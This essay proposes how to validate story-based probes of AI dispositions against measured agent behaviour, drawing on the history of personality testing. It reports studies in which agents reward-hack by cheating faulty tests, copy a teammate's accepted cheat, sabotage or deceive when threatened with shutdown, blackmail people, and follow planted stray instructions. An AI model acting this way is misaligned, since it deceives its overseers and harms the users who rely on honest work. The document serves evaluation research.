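A story prompt or dilemma gives a model one set of circumstances, and the same model may behave very differently in others. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving ten models routine office tasks in 35 scenarios, in industries such as finance and health care. While reading emails and documents, the model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deceiving someone or sabotaging work. The researchers then removed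 the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models misbehaved.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

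All ten models behaved well at least 98% of the time when they faced neither a threat nor an opportunity. Anyone who had watched Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only in those conditions would have thought them equally safe.

The ranking of the ten models when both the threat and the opportunity are present correlates at .96 with their ranking when only the opportunity remains, and at .92 when only the threat remains. Largely the same models misbehaved most in each condition, even though the overall rate of misbehavior changed. This suggests that the models have stable tendencies, which a probe needs if it is to predict anything. But the conditions shared most of their material, so the ranking might change more in unrelated tasks.

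The agents also had to notice the problem themselves. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs with both elements present, but only 30% of its responses contained reasoning that mentioned the threat, the opportunity and the impropriety, and explained its choice. In a written dilemma, the author already points out what is at stake. A model could choose well in every such dilemma and still do harm in an office because it never considered whether an action was wrong.

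Many other details of a situation can affect what a model does. *Propensity Inference* (2026) estimated how 23 models respond to 12 features of a situation, including oversight, whether a harmful action would work, and the date. When it varied the goal a model had to pursue, models from the same family reacted more alike than models from different families.

### What one teammate's cheating can do

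Other agents are also part of the situation. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty automatic test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. That rose to 94% when they could see a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, but was 4% when the record contained only honest work. A sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also increased cheating among agents working alone, with 30 of 68 cheating when it was included and 4 of 68 when it wasn't.

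The record gave agents a method as well as apparent permission. Some agents that behaved honestly alone may not have thought of a way to cheat. Consistent with this, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. But permission also mattered, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

One accepted cheat also changed how models compared with one another:

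| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

When no cheat was in view, GPT-4.1 cheated slightly less than Terra, though that gap could be chance. It cheated far more than Terra once a cheat was in view. A probe that correctly ranked the two models in the first condition would not have predicted this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not be as reliable. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

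The influence could outlast the original problem. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one accepted. The gap nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A tester who starts every probe in a new conversation would therefore miss what an agent picks up during a long job.

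All of these experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, so they can't show how far other kinds of misconduct would spread.

### The same argument about people

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human personality. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that traits were much less useful for prediction than psychologists assumed, because measures of them rarely correlated above about .30 with what people did in a particular situation. For example, a child who cheats on a test may be honest on the playground.

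Seymour Epstein and others replied that a single act is an unreliable measure. Whether someone arrives late on Tuesday depends on traffic and weather, but those influences partly cancel out over a month. Averages over many occasions are much more stable, and personality tests predict them better.

The same arithmetic applies to models. Suppose a probe correlates at .15 with misconduct in any one simulated task, and misconduct in any two tasks also correlates at .15 across models. The probe's correlation with average misconduct over 35 tasks would be:

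.15 × √(35 / (1 + 34 × .15)) = .36

Adding more tasks would help very little, since the correlation could never exceed .39. But a probe that looked almost worthless when tested against one task would turn out to have moderate validity for a model's general tendency. Averaging probably also helps explain why AM-Bench's rankings were so stable, because each rate came from many runs and scenarios.

Averaging across situations does not answer Mischel's objection when only one situation matters. A model might misbehave in 5% of tasks on average, but in nearly all tasks where it sees that a cheat was accepted. A bank that plans to run teams of agents with a shared record needs to know the rate in those tasks.

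Mischel later argued that the way a person's behavior varies across situations can itself be stable, as when someone is reliably aggressive with subordinates and meek with superiors. Models seem to have such patterns too, since no two models in AM-Bench were vulnerable to the same set of threats. Pochampally's results suggest that hypothetical questions may capture some of this pattern within a model, even if they don't show how that model compares with others.

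### Choosing a criterion

To validate a probe, researchers need an outcome that they can measure well, and file changes are among the clearest. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents computer tasks whose instructions left out a necessary piece of information. The agent could find that information in a file or other material it would normally come across, next to an unrelated instruction, such as to create a marker file or register a service. If the agent followed the unrelated instruction, it left a trace on the test computer that a program later checked for.

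Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the unrelated instructions it saw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 12%. GPT-5.5 was the best at finishing tasks but ignored just 27%, so an agent that was good at its task did not necessarily ignore unrelated instructions. Each agent's figure varied little over three runs. The measure is a good criterion because it is reliable, separates models widely, and doesn't require anyone to interpret a transcript. Its weakness is that the unwanted actions were harmless, so an agent that took one, such as creating an unnecessary file, may just be too obliging.

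AM-Bench covers worse conduct but relies on an LLM judge. On a sample of 105 responses, the judge agreed fairly well with a human expert about misconduct (kappa = .79), though it sometimes labeled neutral phrases as malicious. If researchers used a similar judge to score a model's stories, the same errors could affect both the story scores and the AM-Bench scores, making the probe look more valid than it is.

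The two tests also measure different things. Five models took both, and their rankings hardly agree (a rank correlation of .20). GPT-5.5 followed most of the stray instructions it saw but misbehaved in only 4.2% of AM-Bench runs that included both a threat and an opportunity. Five models are too few to establish how the tests are related, but a probe that predicted results on one test well could easily fail to predict results on the other. A claim that a probe predicts "agentic behavior" is therefore too vague to check.

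### Simulated tasks are also stand-ins

Developers want to predict behavior in real use, and even a good simulated task is only a substitute for that. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. That suggests simulations can make a model look safer than it is. But in OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, all six of its models did worse in the tests. Developers therefore can't assume that the error is always in the same direction.

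Training on similar scenarios can also make a simulation a poor criterion. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios that resembled their blackmail test. Its misconduct in the test fell, but its scores on a broader set of alignment checks did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. If a validation study used the blackmail test as its criterion, a probe that correctly rated Sonnet 4.5 as riskier than Opus 4.5 would appear to be wrong.

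Real incidents avoid the problem of staging. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it concealed. More than half involved both. But researchers can't calculate each model's incident rate from the list, because it doesn't include how many tasks each model completed without trouble. A widely used model will appear more often than a rarely used one that is equally prone to misconduct, and an agent that hides its actions well may never appear at all. Researchers could use the cases to design more realistic simulations, then check whether the models that fail those simulations also cause more incidents per million tasks in companies that keep complete logs.

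## What design would avoid repeating psychology's mistakes?

A research team would have to build a probe for one disposition, score it by fixed rules, and compare the scores with separately measured behavior in models it had not used to develop the probe. One projective test for people came close to this standard and did well. With AI, the hardest part would be finding enough models. Reliably detecting a correlation of .30 takes about 85 unrelated models, and there may not be that many.

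### A projective test that worked

The Washington University Sentence Completion Test, developed by the psychologist Jane Loevinger, gives people 36 unfinished sentences and measures how maturely they think about themselves and others. Loevinger called this "ego development" and divided it into eight stages, from Impulsive to Integrated. People at higher stages are expected to control their impulses better and find it easier to take another person's point of view.

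Scorers use a detailed manual to assign each answer to a stage. If someone completes "Raising a family..." with "takes planning", the answer belongs at the Conscientious stage. "Is nice if you can afford children" belongs three stages lower, at the Self-Protective stage, although it is longer. Scorers agree with each other on the stage for about 85% of answers.

Loevinger's team revised the test many times. They drafted scoring rules, applied them to answers they already had, and used the results to improve the rules and sometimes the sentences or the definitions of the stages. Then they tried the new version on new people. Independent researchers have found that people with higher scores are less delinquent and adapt better after a divorce. Lilienfeld and colleagues call the test "arguably the most extensively validated projective technique," but clinicians seldom use it.

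Loevinger wanted psychologists to ask whether any given test was just a bad way of measuring intelligence. In *Intelligence and Maturity*, Cohn and Westenberg examined this question for the sentence completion test by pooling 42 studies with 5,648 people. Scores correlated with intelligence at only .30, and they still predicted the outcome in 29 of 31 statistical tests that controlled for intelligence. Among 245 adolescent psychiatric patients, for example, scores explained a further 13% of the variation in delinquency.

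The correlation with word count was higher, at .54, but the scores remained useful in all five studies that controlled for it. The count of 29 out of 31 is probably too high, because several tests came from the same study and unfavorable results are harder to find. Westenberg also helped develop the children's version.

Even this test predicts only some things. *The Washington University Sentence Completion Test compared with other measures* (1987) found that scores correlated with psychosocial maturity but not with mental health among 107 men followed since age 18.

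### Three principles for building a test

Lilienfeld and colleagues drew three principles from this test and a few other successes. The first is to combine many answers, because any single answer depends too much on the particular question. Loevinger's test often has an internal consistency of .90, which implies an average correlation of only about .20 between pairs of its 36 answers. The total is reliable because the effects of particular questions mostly cancel out. They can't cancel out when a clinician relies on one detail, such as the large eyes in a single drawing.

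The second is to choose material relevant to the trait. In research by Dodge and colleagues, children watched videos in which one child stepped over another's toys and ruined them. Children who thought this was deliberate were more likely to be aggressive in real life. The videos were ambiguous only about the child's intent, which was what the researchers wanted the children to interpret. Hermann Rorschach, by contrast, did not choose his inkblots to bring out aggression or most of the other traits that examiners later inferred from them.

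The third is to revise the test against data and then try it on new people, as Loevinger did. Few other projective tests have gone through this process.

These principles come from looking back at which tests succeeded, so they are sensible advice more than experimental findings. The second is also harder to follow with language models. A prompt about cheating brings out relevant stories, but a model may recognize it as a test of cheating. A prompt could instead describe a situation where cheating is possible without mentioning cheating, such as a bookkeeper finding that the accounts are off by $40 the night before an audit.

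### Deciding in advance what counts as cheating

Suppose a team wants to know whether stories and dilemmas predict cheating by AI agents. It first needs to define cheating, for example as making work appear to pass a check that it doesn't really pass, against instructions and without telling the user.

Next, it prepares 40 simulated tasks of different kinds. In one, an agent must fix a program with a faulty automated test. In another, the agent must complete a table with a missing measurement. A script can detect whether the agent altered the test or entered a number that appears in none of its sources. For cases that need interpretation, people judge the transcript without knowing which model produced it.

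Each model does every task several times, in sessions that contain none of the stories or dilemmas. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire left in the conversation could change the behavior it was supposed to predict, and a story about a successful cheat might do the same.

Before collecting any data, the team publishes its definition, its scoring rules and one main prediction, which is that models whose characters cheat more will also cheat more in the tasks. If the models with the gentlest stories cheat most, the prediction has failed, and the team can't explain this away by deciding afterwards that those models were inhibiting their aggression. The team also says in advance which models it will leave out. Contreras did this, excluding, for example, any model that refused more than 40% of the questions, and listed every later departure from the plan.

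The behavior itself is also a noisy measure, so for each comparison Blandfort and Pawar estimated the correlation that a perfect predictor would have reached. They dropped cases in which a model behaved almost the same way in every situation, since those left little to predict. If noise limits the correlation to .50, a probe's correlation of .40 is very good.

### Writing and scoring the stories

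The team then writes 60 story prompts and 60 dilemmas, varying the workplaces and genres widely because small details can affect the answers. In a 1964 study of figure drawings, women were more likely to draw men with mustaches if the examiner had one.

Scoring rules should be specific. "Does a character make unfinished work look finished?" leaves less room for a scorer's own associations than "How dishonest is this story?" All stories should be about the same length, so that wordier models don't have more room to mention cheating. The scorers, human or AI, shouldn't know which model wrote a story or how that model behaved in the tasks.

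Stories and dilemmas need separate scores, at least at first, because they may measure different things. Contreras's study used two kinds of question about the same tendencies, and the models' rankings on one kind were unrelated to their rankings on the other.

The team tests all this on 20 models, discards prompts that get the same response from every model, and clarifies the scoring rules. It then repeats the process with new stories.

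### Testing the probe on unfamiliar models

Revision can also produce a test that only seems to work. Suppose none of the 120 prompts has anything to do with cheating. With 20 models, about six prompts will still correlate significantly with cheating by chance, three of them in the predicted direction. If the team keeps those three, its probe will look valid for the 20 models but won't predict cheating in any others.

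To prevent this, the team sets other models aside at the start. After it finishes revising, it freezes the prompts and scoring rules and runs the final comparison only once. Blandfort and Pawar did something similar with test situations. They chose their settings on one set and wrote down their claims before looking at the results for the other. They also kept the blackmail and leak simulations out of the tuning. This is a harder and more realistic test, since people who use a probe will often want to predict behavior its designers never studied.

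The models set aside should come from different families, meaning groups that share a developer or ancestor. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, shows how related models can affect a result. It used a panel of models to choose its grammar questions. On questions chosen without their own developer's panel member, Meta's models scored 0.12 higher, and those from DeepSeek and xAI scored 0.07 higher. The effect was negligible for Google's and OpenAI's models.

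Finally, an independent team repeats the study with new prompts and tasks, and both teams publish their results even if the probe fails. After checking the evidence in Exner's Rorschach manual, Mihura and colleagues called for guidelines on test developers' unpublished studies and for a way to correct data errors in the literature. A company that sells or relies on its own probe would have the same reasons as any test publisher to leave failures unpublished.

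### Is the score about cheating at all?

Even if the final comparison gives a correlation of .35 between cheating in stories and cheating in tasks, the stories might be measuring something broader, such as how dark a model's fiction is. Researchers can check this with the method Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which is to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

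Here the team could add bluntness, which it has no reason to expect more often in models that cheat. It scores how blunt the characters in the stories are, and how blunt the agent's messages to coworkers are during the tasks. These results are invented:

| | Cheating in stories | Bluntness in stories | Cheating in tasks | Bluntness in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in stories | (.81) | | | |
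| Bluntness in stories | .62 | (.80) | | |
| Cheating in tasks | .35 | .31 | (.86) | |
| Bluntness in tasks | .29 | .33 | .20 | (.85) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities. Between stories and tasks, cheating correlates at .35 and bluntness at .33. Both correlations are respectable, and a team that had measured only cheating might have done no further tests.

But .35 should also be clearly higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are .31 and .29. It is only slightly higher, so the bluntness of a model's characters predicts its cheating almost as well as their cheating does. It should also be higher than the correlation between the two story scores, but that is .62, so the stories probably reflect a general tendency to write unpleasant characters. With three or more traits, the team could also check whether the traits correlate in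 the same pattern under both methods.

Campbell and Fiske found that many tests failed such checks. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' honesty and also took a word-association test that was supposed to measure it. The two measures of honesty correlated at .12. The children's ratings of honesty correlated at .74 with their ratings of courtesy, probably because they gave classmates they liked good marks for everything.

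AI benchmarks have similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Two benchmarks' rankings were more similar when they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a subject. When Desai and colleagues sorted the formats into just two groups, those scored by an LLM judge and all others, sharing a subject no longer made the rankings more similar.

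Campbell and Fiske recommended using methods that are as independent of each other as possible, so the cheating study should not use the same LLM judge for the stories and the agent transcripts. A judge biased against one model's style could give that model high scores on both, and that bias would make the probe look valid. A program that checks for altered files would be far more independent of the judge that reads the stories.

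### What the probe has to beat

A valid probe is still useless if something simpler predicts cheating equally well. The team should compare it with at least five alternatives:

| Baseline | How the team would get it |
|---|---|
| Direct question | Ask the model how often it would cheat on tasks like these |
| Capability | Look up its score on tests of general ability |
| Developer | Average the cheating rates of the same company's other models |
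| Response length | Count the words in its unedited answers |
| Short behavioral test | Give it five simulated tasks that are not among the 40 |

The team enters these into a regression first, then adds the probe and measures the gain. Capability is an obvious rival. Suppose weaker models both write more cheating characters and cheat more, with capability correlating at -.50 with each. If the story score correlates with cheating at .30, the correlation after controlling for capability is:

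(.30 − .50 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .07

Almost everything the stories seemed to reveal was about ability. Desai and colleagues found a real case of this in BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

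Information about other models can predict a model's behavior surprisingly well. When Blandfort and Pawar predicted which situations would lead a model to misbehave, the average behavior of other models in those situations correlated with the model's own at .53. Every method that questioned or tested the model itself did worse on average. An average across other models can't show which of two models is more likely to cheat, but a separate average for each developer's models might.

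The short behavioral test may be the hardest for a probe to beat. In the earlier averaging example, the probe correlated with each task no more strongly than the tasks did with one another. One extra simulated task would therefore correlate with average misconduct over the other 35 as strongly as the entire probe did (.36), and five extra tasks together would correlate with it at about .64.

### How many stories does each model need to write?

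Suppose models' scores on any two story prompts correlate at .30. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a total over several prompts, and for 10 it is:

(10 × .30) / (1 + 9 × .30) = .81

So about 10 stories are enough for a reliability of .80. If the scores correlated at only .10, the team would need 36.

The stories must come from different prompts. If all ten were about the same bookkeeper, much of the model's score might reflect something peculiar to that prompt.

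More stories also improve prediction, up to a point. If the score on a single story correlates with cheating at .15, a total over 10 stories will correlate at about .25. Even an unlimited number would reach only .27, because the 10-story total already has little noise left to remove. A team with 60 prompts would therefore gain almost nothing by adding more.

### How many models does the study need?

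A study's power is the chance that it will detect a correlation that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, that requires roughly these numbers of independent models:

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| .10 | 783 |
| .20 | 194 |
| .30 | 85 |
| .40 | 47 |
| .53 | 25 |

Contreras used 25 models, a fairly large number for this kind of research. If a probe's true correlation with cheating were .30, a study of that size would detect it only about 31% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the correlation, because a correlation across 25 models must reach about .40 to be significant. If journals printed only the significant results, readers would think the probe better than it is, much as they did with projective tests for child sexual abuse.

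Additional stories can't make up for a shortage of models, because even a thousand from each model would add no new cases.

Controlling for capability and the other baselines requires even more models. If doing so lowers the probe's correlation from .30 to .20, the team would need about 200 models to confirm the remaining correlation.

### Related models count for less

These calculations assume the models are independent, but many are closely related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same Llama-7B architecture and found they belonged to six separate family trees. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) also used 21 models, from five families, and puts its effective sample size closer to five.

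How much information is lost depends on how similar models in the same family are. Suppose the team finds 85 models in 17 families of five, and two models from the same family correlate at .70 in both their story scores and their cheating. The sample then provides about as much information as 29 unrelated models would.

Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that separates what a whole family shares from what is particular to each language. In that analysis, two features of grammar were correlated across families, but it was unclear whether they were also correlated within them. AI researchers could use the same method to estimate both correlations, since a company comparing successive versions of its own chatbot needs the one within a family, and somebody choosing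 between companies needs the one across families.

The number of model families is also limited. The 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested came from 31 families. Even if every family were independent, a study with 31 cases could reliably detect only correlations of about .48 or larger. Several laboratories would probably have to pool results from successive generations of models, using the same frozen prompts, before they could confirm a correlation of .30.

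### Training models to differ

Researchers can partly make up for this shortage by creating their own cases. The experiment proposed earlier, with 20 deceptive and 20 honest copies of one model, would work for cheating too. Because the copies start out identical and are randomly assigned to groups, differences in capability or developer can't explain a difference in their stories. Researchers could not randomly assign people to become dishonest.

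With 20 copies in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. That is a large difference, with about 82% of the cheating copies scoring above the average honest copy. The team should also train some copies on only a little cheating. Otherwise it will compare two extremes, which can make a weak probe look strong.

All the copies would share the original model's storytelling habits, so the team would have to repeat the experiment with models from several families. Training can also have side effects. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behavior, the behavior changed, and the predictions partly described the models before training. A team that alters a model must therefore measure its stories and behavior again.

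Experiments on models that researchers have deliberately altered can show that a probe is capable of detecting a disposition, and can eliminate bad probes early, but only tests on released models can show whether it detects the dispositions that arise in practice. A probe might detect cheating that researchers put in on purpose, yet miss cheating that a model learned because its ordinary training rewarded it.

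### Is the study worth its cost?

This design would be expensive, whereas probes are appealing because they are cheap. If 85 models each attempt 40 tasks 10 times, the team has to run 34,000 simulations. At a dollar each, that would be $34,000, plus the cost of designing the tasks and checking the transcripts. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end AI chips for their much shorter tests. They have published their results, so anyone with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

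A large AI company could afford this, and the team would have to pay for it only once for each version of the probe. The more serious objection is that the study would leave the team with 40 good tests of cheating, which it could use directly. Running a new model on five of them, 10 times each, would cost $50 at the same price per run. A set of stories might cost a few dollars, but the saving is too small to matter to anyone deciding whether to release a major model.

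Probes would be more valuable for behavior that testers can't easily stage, such as what an agent does over several months or among hundreds of other agents. But the team would have no such behavior to validate the probe against, so it would have to validate the probe on shorter tasks and assume the result carries over. Keeping one kind of task out of development, as Blandfort and Pawar did, gives some indication of whether that assumption is reasonable. A probe that worked for programming and bookkeeping but failed for customer service would be a poor guide to a project lasting months.

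### What each level of evidence would justify

Lilienfeld and colleagues warned that even a score with good scientific support may not be ready for routine use. The same caution suggests matching the use of a probe to the evidence for it:

| What researchers have shown | What testers could reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Scorers agree, and a model's scores are stable across prompts | Describe how the model writes |
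| Scores separate altered models from unaltered copies | Look for unexpected effects of training in the same family |
| Scores predict cheating in unfamiliar released models, and an independent team has replicated this | Decide which models to test more thoroughly |
| Scores also improve on all five baselines | Include them in an estimate of risk, alongside tests of behavior |
| Reviewers make better decisions when they see the scores | Make the probe a routine part of reviews before release |

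Psychologists have a design called manipulated assessment for the last of these. Researchers randomly choose which therapists receive a patient's test results, then compare how the patients fare. In 2000, Lilienfeld and colleagues found no evidence that any projective test improved treatment, and noted that the MMPI had not been shown to improve it either.

An AI company could run a similar trial with its safety reviewers. Each reviewer would get the usual information about a set of older models, and half the reviewers would also see the story scores. The reviewers would decide which models needed restrictions, and the company would compare their decisions with how the models had behaved in use. If the reviewers who saw the scores did no better, the company could drop the probe, even if it had predicted cheating well in the study.

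None of these results would make honest stories a sufficient reason to release a model. Serious misconduct may be too rare for the probe to detect reliably, and the developer may have trained the model on similar prompts. Developers should therefore never skip a behavioral test because a model scored well on the probe.
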